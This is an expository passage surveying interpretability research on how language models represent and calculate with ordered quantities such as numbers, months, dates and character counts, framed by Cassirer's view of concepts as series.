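In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles tend to grow with their period, which brings successive numbers relatively closer. The distances between numbers had a striking period of 10, but they also grew with the difference between the numbers, almost evenly for numbers from 0 to 9. GPT-J's mistakes were consistent with both patterns. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent exactly 10 too high. The researchers suspected that GPT-J was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more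 likely when the sum required a carry. The logits had a period of about 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also got high scores.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva had started from similar mistakes in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6 per cent of the time for the units digit and 8 per cent for the hundreds digit. If the model compared positions on a line, numbers that differ by hundreds should be much easier to tell apart than numbers that differ by units.

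The researchers proposed that the model represents each decimal digit of a number on a separate circle. They fitted circular probes, like those Engels and colleagues had used for weekdays, to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of the test numbers with Llama and 92 per cent with Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20 per cent, and a probe using a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the tokens alone can't explain the result.

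Their intervention was less successful. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, so that 375 becomes 325 when the tens digit moves. With prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Llama gave the exact intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. Moving the activation along a line to the target number worked less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

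A code with one circle per digit gives numbers different neighbours than a helix does. With circles of radius 1, the squared distance from 14 is 0.38 to both 15 and 24, while from 19 to 20 it is 0.76 because both digits change. But the probes can't distinguish the two codes. A helix's circle of period 10 is also a circle for the units digit, and its circle of period 100 passes through the tens digits in order. If we turn the second circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number from 0 to 99 lies within 18 degrees of the correct position for its tens digit, so a probe would recover that digit perfectly. Comparing the step from 19 to 20 with the step from 14 to 15 would be a better test, since only the digit code makes the first step longer.

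### Why different models share the same periods

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, and in word vectors such as GloVe. The same periods appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A peak in the Fourier transform is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers beyond how often they occur.

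They compared these peaks with a stricter test, whether a linear probe can tell a number's remainder on division by $T$ from its vector. A theorem explains why a system can pass one test and fail the other. Let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average for all $N$ numbers. The total Fourier power $\Phi_T$ at period $T$ and its harmonics then satisfies

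$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 .$$

The power measures only how far apart the class averages are. If the numbers within each class are widely scattered, the classes overlap and no linear probe can separate them, no matter how high the peak is.

Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text to see what separates the classes. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). For remainders after division by 10, a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older design, stayed at chance despite its higher peak, but it improved when they added connections that let information skip layers.

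They then altered the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained, but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they replaced the numbers in one passage with those from another, the score fell to 29. When they left the numbers in place but showed the model only one at a time, it scored 45. So the classes come partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

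Training on addition alone can produce the same classes. Models trained on sums of up to nine digits, read in blocks of three, have to compute the remainder of each block's sum on division by 1,000, and they developed nearly perfect classes for 2, 5 and 10. Models whose sums always fitted into one token did not, and their number vectors varied with the random starting point. Training in base 15 produced classes for 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16, whose factors above 1 all share the divisor 2, produced none. The similarity between models therefore reflects the way we write numbers at least as much as the numbers themselves.

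### An order built out of classes

The members of a residue class share a mark, such as "ends in 4", as the class view requires. A defender of that view could say that the model describes 14 by a list of marks: it is even, it leaves 4 when divided by 5, and it lies between 10 and 20. Fu and colleagues' probes support no more than this, because they would score just as well if the order of the ten classes were shuffled.

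Finding circles doesn't rule out unordered classes either. Ten vectors at right angles, one for each final digit, are mathematically equivalent to circles with periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2 together with a pair of points for even and odd, provided that these have the right sizes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled-number control can't distinguish ordered from unordered classes, because shuffling broke up the classes as well as their order. A more specific control would swap whole classes, for instance by treating every final 4 as a 7 and vice versa.

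The argument that numbers form a series rests on the step from one number to the next. On a helix, this step rotates a number's position on the four circles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees and moves it a fixed distance along the straight component, whichever number we start from. This is the constant relation that Cassirer asked for, even though consecutive numbers can be far apart on the helix. The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding their angles, which depends on this relation. If the classes were shuffled, the angle for 27 plus the angle for 35 would no longer give the angle for 62. Evidence for the Clock algorithm is therefore evidence for order too, although nobody has found the multiplication that the algorithm needs.

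The helix is best described as an order built from classes, much like decimal notation. A number's last digit determines its class, the classes follow each other in a cycle, and a slower cycle or a linear component distinguishes numbers in the same class.

### Counting characters

Character counts are closer to a continuum. Many texts in a model's training data have lines of limited width, so the model has to predict when a line will end. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by giving it prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

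They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve in the order of the counts, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. In a sparse dictionary they found ten features that divide up the curve. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next at 45 to 65. The ranges grew wider as the count rose. At most counts two features were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them, so ten features could reproduce 150 positions quite accurately.

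To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers gave it a 42-character line with a limit of 50 characters, where the next word was "aluminum". The word didn't fit, so the model predicted a line break. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count, the prediction changed accordingly. Erasing this part for all texts made its predictions much worse only where a line break came next.

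A straight line could hold the counts in order, but a curve has two advantages. First, it keeps the counts further apart. Models rescale their activations, so they can't easily make one vector 150 times as long as another, and 150 positions on a shorter line would be too close together. Second, a curve can be rotated. The model has another curve for the width of the line of text, and one of its attention heads rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest when the line of text is almost full. A single matrix does this for widths from 40 to 150. The researchers read this matrix from the model's own weights, so it is stronger evidence of a common step than any of the weekday experiments provide.

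On this curve, neighbouring counts have neighbouring positions, unlike on the helix with equal radii. The similarity between counts rises and falls slightly with distance, which the researchers explain as a side effect of fitting a sharply bent curve into few dimensions. The curve is not strictly a continuum, because a line can't contain 42.5 characters. The probes were typically off by about five characters, so at this stage the model seems to have more of an estimate of the count than an exact number.

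### Which shape fits best

For dates and times, Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a line with logarithmic spacing, a semicircle, a logarithmic semicircle, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and clusters at equal distances with no order. They tested eight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on questions like the one about who took a bus first. For each question, the table gives the shape with the lowest stress at the end of the prompt.

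| What the question depends on | Best shape | Models out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | circle | 7 |
| Time of day | circle | 7 |
| Date of a historical event, 1900 to 2000 | semicircle | 6 |
| Length of an activity | logarithmic line | 8 |
| How often something happens | logarithmic line | 8 |
| Season of a date | clusters | 8 |
| Whether a month is cold or warm | clusters | 4 |
| Part of the day | clusters | 8 |

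Ordered shapes fitted better than unordered clusters for every question about a date, a time or a duration. The logarithmic spacing is less certain, because the researchers had chosen durations that were logarithmically spaced, from a day to several years. They needed 500 rounds of resampling to clearly identify the best-fitting shape for each question, and they suggest that a model may have several valid shapes at once.

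Clusters fitted best when the question required a class. The same sentences about birthdays produced a circle when the model had to find the oldest person and clusters when it had to find the one born in summer. This suggests that a model can turn a series into classes when a question requires it. But the result for seasons is weak evidence that their order is missing. With only four seasons, a linear map can often place the averages at the corners of a square as easily as at equal distances from one another.

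A good fit also doesn't mean that a model can use the order. The dates fit a circle best in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with a stress of 0.04. But this model named the right person only 36 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among three names. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had twice the stress and answered 81 per cent correctly. A circle is also an odd shape for this question, which depends on the linear order of the dates.

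The researchers added random noise to the date's activation at the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in two dimensions of the fitted shape reduced the model's accuracy, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in those two dimensions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it uses their circular arrangement, because noise would blur a set of unordered points just as much as a circle.

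## Whether models calculate with the order

A model can represent the months in order without using that order to calculate anything. GPT-2 is an example. What matters most for Cassirer's view of concepts is whether models use the step from one member of a series to the next. Two findings from 2023, one from a tiny network that only did addition and one from ordinary language models, suggested that neural networks can learn such a step.

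### Adding by rotation in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorised sums would not have helped with the unseen ones, so the network must have learned a general method.

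The researchers recovered this method from the network's weights. The network places each number $a$ on several circles, at an angle of $360ka/113$ degrees on circle $k$. It then adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ using the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, and gives each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right) ,$$

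where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 at the correct answer. This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network fell to guessing, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

A network that used only one circle would be prone to errors. On the circle with $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

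Consecutive numbers aren't next to each other on any of these circles. On the first circle, adding 1 turns a point by 44.6 degrees, and a number's nearest neighbours are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. This doesn't interfere with modular addition, because modular addition doesn't single out the number 1. If we multiply every number by 14, modulo 113, all the sums remain correct. Adding 1 still turns every point on a given circle by the same angle, so the network has the constant step that Cassirer asked for.

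Later work found that rotation is not the only solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task, and proposes a single abstract algorithm that would cover them. All these networks were trained only on arithmetic, so the results show what a network can do but not how a language model calculates with months.

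### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that turn an item in a series into the next one. They passed the vector for a single token, such as "Monday", through the model's first MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block of neurons in each layer that works on one token at a time) and then through one attention head. They converted the result into logits and checked whether "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. They call a head a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens from eight sequences, which include the numbers up to 200, the days, the months and the letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

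A successor head applies the same matrix to every token, but a matrix can also store a list of unrelated links, as the example of seven orthogonal weekdays showed. We therefore need to know whether the links have anything in common. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues split the vector for the item at place $i$ in sequence $s$ into two parts,

$$\mathbf{x}_{i,s} \approx \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{v}_s ,$$

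one for the place and one for the sequence. They tested the split on Roman numerals, which they had not used to find it. The place from "VIII" combined with the sequence from "January" gave "August". With months, this worked for every numeral up to XII except I, V and X, which are also single letters. The numeral I gave "September", apparently because I is the ninth letter of the alphabet.

The model represents an item's place in its sequence at least partly by the last digit of its position number. One feature was active on "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained only on numbers found the last digit of an item's place for 94 of 102 items from the other seven sequences. The step from February to March therefore shares features with the steps from 2 to 3 and from 32 to 33, which is hard to explain if each sequence has its own list. The head might still store ten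 separate links, one for each digit.

Replacing one digit's feature with another's was less reliable. When the researchers removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth", as it should. Changing to a higher digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53 per cent for months. Changing to a lower digit rarely worked, because the heads favour later items in general. The replacement failed altogether for days and letters.

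Other studies found that successor heads don't all work the same way. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 that passes the successor test for 87 per cent of the numerals it was given. Given a month, this head outputs the next rank instead of the next month, as if February were "second". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three continued 76 to 81 per cent of sequences correctly, but evidently not by the same mechanism. In OLMo and OLMoE, the best candidate heads attended mainly to the latest item, as Gould and colleagues had described. In Pythia 1B, the best candidate gave 91 per cent of its attention to the token before the latest item.

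### Six months after August

A successor head moves one step along a series, but a question such as "What month is six months after August?" requires six steps. If the months are arranged in a ring, the answer is half a turn away, and a model could find it by rotation, as the small network did. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this. They found that it instead adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

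For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the questions about months, 92 per cent of those about weekdays and 97 per cent of those about hours on the 24-hour clock.

The model's errors were a first hint that it does not rotate a ring, since a rotation should work equally well whether the answer falls before or after New Year. On questions with steps of up to two years, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 per cent of the time otherwise. Longer steps explain part of this gap, but even for steps of up to twelve months, the published accuracies imply that the model was right 100 per cent of the time within the same year and about 67 per cent of the time beyond it. The gap does not always appear, however. In the earlier study by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right, so it missed at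 most one of the 78 that crossed the end of the year. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the errors.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues searched the activations at the last token for small subspaces that each carry one part of the question. They adjusted each subspace until swapping its contents between two prompts changed the answer as intended. For example, copying the contents of the month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the number of steps worked on at least 93 per cent of new pairs of prompts. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the whole answer began to work. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18.

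At that layer, the researchers found no ring for the answer. Circular probes detected the ring for the starting day or month on its own token at every stage, but they didn't reliably detect one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Wurgaft and colleagues steered this model along a ring at layer 28, well after the addition. At that depth, the answers to questions about letters and people's ages lay on open curves, so the activations had by then taken on the shape of the particular concept.

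Patching showed that the model instead has the ordinary sum at layer 18. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the answer to "6 + 8 =", which is 14, and put it into a question about months. The model then answered "February", which is the 14th month if you keep counting past December. Such patches succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time.

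In the reverse patch, inserting the answer part of "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14 or 114. Counting outputs like 114 as correct, these patches produced the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, and they never made a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the patches produced different numbers for them. The activation at layer 18 therefore still represents a sum.

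This also explains many of the errors. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer when asked which month comes twenty months after October, although 20 plus 10 is an easy sum. On the month questions it got wrong, patching still recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

### Number circles and 28 neurons

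The sum lies on the circles of the number helix. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and applied them unchanged to the calendar questions. At layer 18, the calendar sums formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They then steered the model along these circles. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so moving it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

On average, this steering worked for months, weekdays and hours, although the probes were not trained on calendar questions. But it required making the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results varied from question to question. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". The circles influence the answer, but they may not contain all the information the later layers use.

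Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer 18 MLP. The researchers selected them because their output points strongly into the subspace that holds the result of plain sums. The table's third column gives the accuracy with these neurons switched off, and the fourth gives it with all the other neurons in that MLP switched off instead.

| Task, with range of steps | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
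|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The model still does much better than guessing without the 28 neurons, so other parts must also contribute. The selection probably misses some neurons with long periods, because most of the additional errors in the test on plain sums (fourth column) involved two large numbers.

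Each neuron's response repeats with one of the periods. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, and responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". For a question about four hours after 18:00, the neurons with period 5 together indicate that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it could be 2, 7, 12, 17 or 22. The neurons with other periods narrow this down to 22. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer.

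These neurons also do something close to the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. In Llama, every MLP neuron takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them. On the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of steps. Adding angles requires this kind of product. On plain sums, both readings mix the two numbers, so the method is less clear.

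Weekdays are the least tidy case. Patches between weekday questions and sums fit best if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 10 from 0. The next Monday is then 12, which looks the same as 2, Monday's number when Saturday is 0. The researchers don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days, but switching off the addition neurons clearly damages its answers to weekday questions.

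### How the ring can still change the answer

These results can be reconciled with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by moving the day or month to another place on its circle. They moved it on the token that names the day or month, where the circle identifies the input. The model does the calculation later, at the last token. If we move August to September's place, the model adds 9 instead of 8, so the answer shifts by a month without any rotation around the circle.

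It is less clear how the model gets from a position on the ring to the number 8. A linear map can only stretch the ring into an ellipse, which the twelve months go round once, whereas they go round a number circle of period 5 2.4 times. So the model must either convert the position nonlinearly or take the number from another part of the activation. Some conversion seems likely in the models Engels and colleagues tested, because they averaged out everything but the circle and still changed the answers. The conversion could be a table with one entry for each month, in which case the order of the months around the ring would play no part in the arithmetic.

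The two studies also report different accuracies. For the same ranges of steps, Llama 3 8B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B on weekdays (59 against 92 per cent) but better on months (99 against 82). The studies used different versions of the model and different prompts (sentences to complete in one, questions in the other). Wording alone can have a large effect. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, its accuracy fell from 81 to 19 per cent. Nobody has run both sets of prompts on both versions, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompts.

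### August as the eighth month

The results are evidence against the idea that the ring of months shows the model applying the rule of a series. Llama-3.1-8B has the ring but does not find the answer by moving around it, so we cannot infer how a model calculates from the presence of an ordered ring.

The results are more favourable to Cassirer's view of the concept itself. August enters the calculation only as the eighth month, so a plain 8 can replace it. Its other properties, such as having 31 days or being a summer month in the northern hemisphere, do not affect the sum. This is close to Dedekind's account of number, in which only an element's position matters.

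The model uses the same neurons for months, hours and plain sums, so it does not look up the final answer in a table of 144 questions. Earlier we asked whether a step learned on some members of a series carries over to the rest. Here, circles that the researchers found using only plain sums could steer answers about months, so the step carries over from one series to another. Someone who views concepts as classes could still reply that "August" is a label, and that the model looks up the number 8 in a list of twelve pairs, which may be true of the first stage.

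However, this is a step for numbers that the model reuses for months. It follows a linear order, in which 14 comes after 12 and is different from 2, so Llama-3.1-8B calculates with the order of the whole numbers. It treats the year as a cycle, in which January follows December, only when it turns the sum back into a month.

How far this applies to other models is unknown. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several language models, so other models also do arithmetic in base 10. But they studied ordinary arithmetic, not calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and asked it only to count forwards. They did not ask which month comes four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September. A model that had learned the order as a general rule should be able to use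 it to answer these questions too.

They also left open how the model turns 14 into February. Its accuracy on months is 100 per cent for sums up to 12, 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24, and 31 per cent for sums from 25 to 36. Accuracy might fall in this way if the model had learned to subtract 12 until the result is small enough, and each subtraction could go wrong. It might also fall this way if the model had learned separate links from sums to months and had rarely seen the larger sums.

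## How word statistics produce the order

A language model could learn the order of the months without calculating with it, because people write the names of close months near each other more often than those of distant months. For example, "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circular arrangement of months in model representations from this pattern in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

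### From word counts to coordinates

The proof starts from a table with a score for every pair of words. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$. The score is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

It is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often.

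Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word one fixed vector, as GloVe does. In effect, it fits vectors whose dot products $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j$ match the scores $M_{ij}$, so the table of scores determines the geometry. We can work out the words' positions from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every word.

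### Four seasons and four unordered words

Four words are enough to see how an order arises. Suppose that each season scores 3 with itself, 2 with the seasons next to it and 1 with the opposite season. These scores are invented, and only their pattern matters. For spring, summer, autumn and winter, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

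Multiplying it by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives $(2, 0, -2, 0)$, so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The same is true of $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. The list $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 8, but it gives all four seasons the same coordinate and so doesn't separate them. The list $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has eigenvalue 0 and contributes nothing. That leaves a single plane, where the seasons form a square in the right order, with spring at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$.

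Now take four words with no order among them, such as "hammer", "violin", "lizard" and "cheese", and let each score 3 with itself and 1 with each of the others. The eigenvalues are 6, 2, 2 and 2. The first again belongs to the coordinate that all four words share. The other three are equal, so no plane fits the words better than any other, and the words form a regular tetrahedron, with every pair the same distance apart.

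The same procedure can produce a hierarchy of classes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied words such as "bird" and "fish", paired under "animal", and "flower" and "tree", paired under "plant". They found that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a bird is a kind of animal. They proved that in a regular tree of such words, the first of the leading eigenvectors that separate branches split the broad branches, and later ones split the finer branches. In the four-word version, each word scores 2 with its partner and 1 with each of the other two. The vectors of word2vec and of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, showed this broad-to-fine order.

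| Pattern | Scores with itself and the other three | Eigenvalues | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 2, 0 | square |
| Unordered classes | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | regular tetrahedron |
| Two pairs of classes | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 7, 3, 1, 1 | tetrahedron stretched along one axis |

Word statistics therefore produce whichever pattern the text contains, whether a series, a class or something in between. For example, if neighbouring seasons score 1.5 instead of 2, the eigenvalues are 7, 2, 2 and 1. The seasons still form a square when seen from above, but spring and autumn now lie above the plane and summer and winter below it. As the neighbours' score falls to 1, this bent square turns into the tetrahedron.

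### The theorem for twelve months

The argument for the months follows the same steps. Karkada and colleagues assume that the score of two months depends only on the interval between them, a property they call translation symmetry. January and March then have the same score as June and August, and each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place.

Next, take a wave that goes through a whole number $n$ of cycles in a year. Moving it along by a month gives a wave with the same number of cycles. Multiplying it by the table adds up such moved copies, so the result is the same wave with a different height. The waves are therefore the eigenvectors, and if $C(d)$ is the score of two months that are $d$ months apart, their eigenvalues are

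$$\lambda_n = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n d}{12}\right) .$$

With 4 in place of 12, this formula gives the 8, 2, 2 and 0 of the seasons. After we drop the constant coordinate, month $k$ lies at

$$\big(a_1\cos\theta_k,\; a_1\sin\theta_k,\; a_2\cos 2\theta_k,\; a_2\sin 2\theta_k,\; \dots\big), \qquad \theta_k = 30k \text{ degrees},$$

where $a_n$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_n}$. The first two coordinates form a circle. They also dominate if co-occurrence fades smoothly with the interval. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially. When the fading is slow, the wave with two cycles a year has only about a quarter of the variance of the wave with one. If each month co-occurred only with itself, all the waves would be equally strong and the months would be at right angles to one another, like separate labels.

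The wave with two cycles bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues saw this kind of bending in Mistral's representations of days and months when they added a third dimension to the two-dimensional plots of Engels and colleagues.

Years have a beginning and an end, so their table doesn't wrap around. The slowest wave runs roughly from the early years to the late ones, and the next separates the middle years from both ends. Plotted against each other, the two waves form an open loop, which explains how the years of the twentieth century could look round in GPT-2.

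### Tests on Wikipedia and on Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared them with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model. Both the vectors and the activations had the predicted shapes for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The theory predicted the relative strength of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size. This is because real tables have many negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the proof excludes.

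Some years and months don't fit the pattern. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles. "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. Gemma can use context to correct this. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the circle became rounder from layer to layer, but when the month stood alone, "May" stayed out of place. A theory that gives each word a single vector can't explain this correction. Gemma also represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly, because it reads years digit by digit.

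The theorem also explains why linear probes can recover years from activations. A few slow waves give a rough date, and each faster wave makes it more precise. In word vectors for 1900 to 2020, the error fell at about the predicted rate. Word counts alone should therefore be enough for a date probe to succeed.

The proof covers only word vectors, and the resemblance is the only evidence that it extends to language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides part of the missing connection. It describes how real models transform their geometry layer by layer and reports that the average effect of attention over a body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence.

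### Erasing the months' own scores

The ring comes from more than how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together no more often than chance predicts. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months from the text would have much the same effect on the table. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the right order.

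The order survives because many other words are associated with particular times of year. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the small example, we can give each season a companion word, say "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". Each companion scores 3 with itself and its own season, 2 with adjacent seasons and their companions, and 1 with the opposite season and its companion. We set all sixteen scores among the seasons to 0. The three largest eigenvalues are then about 12.9, 3.2 and 3.2. If we keep only these three, the seasons again form a square in order, about two-thirds as large as before.

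The order depends on keeping only some of the dimensions. The vectors then have to follow the main patterns in the whole table, and erasing 144 of its 625 million scores hardly affects those patterns. If all the dimensions were kept, the vectors could reproduce the erased scores exactly, and the seasons would have no order among themselves.

Karkada and colleagues also tested the twelve months with only a few other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

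Both sides of the dispute about concepts can use this result. The time of year acts as a hidden variable that orders hundreds of words at once, which fits the serial view. But a defender of classes can point out that each month gets its place from marks, such as being a month for skiing, and that February lies next to March because they share many of these marks.

### Sharing space

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the circle can depend on a model having too few dimensions to give each word its own. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage. With 1,000 dimensions, the autoencoder has to store the words in superposition, so each word present also affects the reconstruction of others.

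Prieto and colleagues show that this interference can help a network when words are correlated, although researchers usually treat it as noise that the network has to suppress. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so when one word is present, it helps the network restore the other. The months formed a circle in this network too.

As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved towards separate directions at right angles and their order disappeared. The Roman numerals from I to X kept their order for longer. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle, while one with twelve gave each its own direction. This network only has to record which words are present, so an order helps only by saving space. But word2vec's dot products have to match the scores, so with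 the original table the circle remains regardless of the number of dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish such circles from those that a network needs for a calculation. They call a feature presence-coding if it indicates whether something is there, and value-coding if a linear probe can read a quantity from it. To get value-coding features without correlations in the data, they trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, showing it each pair only once. The network developed a map of the cities. The intact network was 98 per cent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 93 per cent when only the map's coordinates were kept, and to 22 per cent when they were removed.

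Presence-coding resembles a class label, and value-coding resembles a position in a series. We can't use a linear probe to determine which of the two explains a given circle, because Karkada and colleagues found that word statistics alone make dates readable. Both explanations may apply to a language model, since months are correlated in its training text and it also has to answer questions about them.

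### When distance along a curve is meaningful

Neither explanation guarantees that distances between activations match distances between dates. Modell and colleagues give a condition under which they do. Suppose that each value of a concept has its own activation of length 1, that the activation changes continuously with the value, and that for values a small distance $d$ apart, the cosine similarity is about $1 - c\,d^2$ for some constant $c$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a small step has length

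$$\sqrt{2 - 2(1 - c\,d^2)} = \sqrt{2c}\; d .$$

A path consists of many small steps, so its length in activation space is $\sqrt{2c}$ times its length in the concept. The constant only changes the unit. The result applies only to distances along the curve.

They tested this on vectors from an OpenAI model that represents whole texts. For the days of the year, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between two dates. The match for colours was weaker. In both tests, they first had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components, although the remaining components also contained structure.

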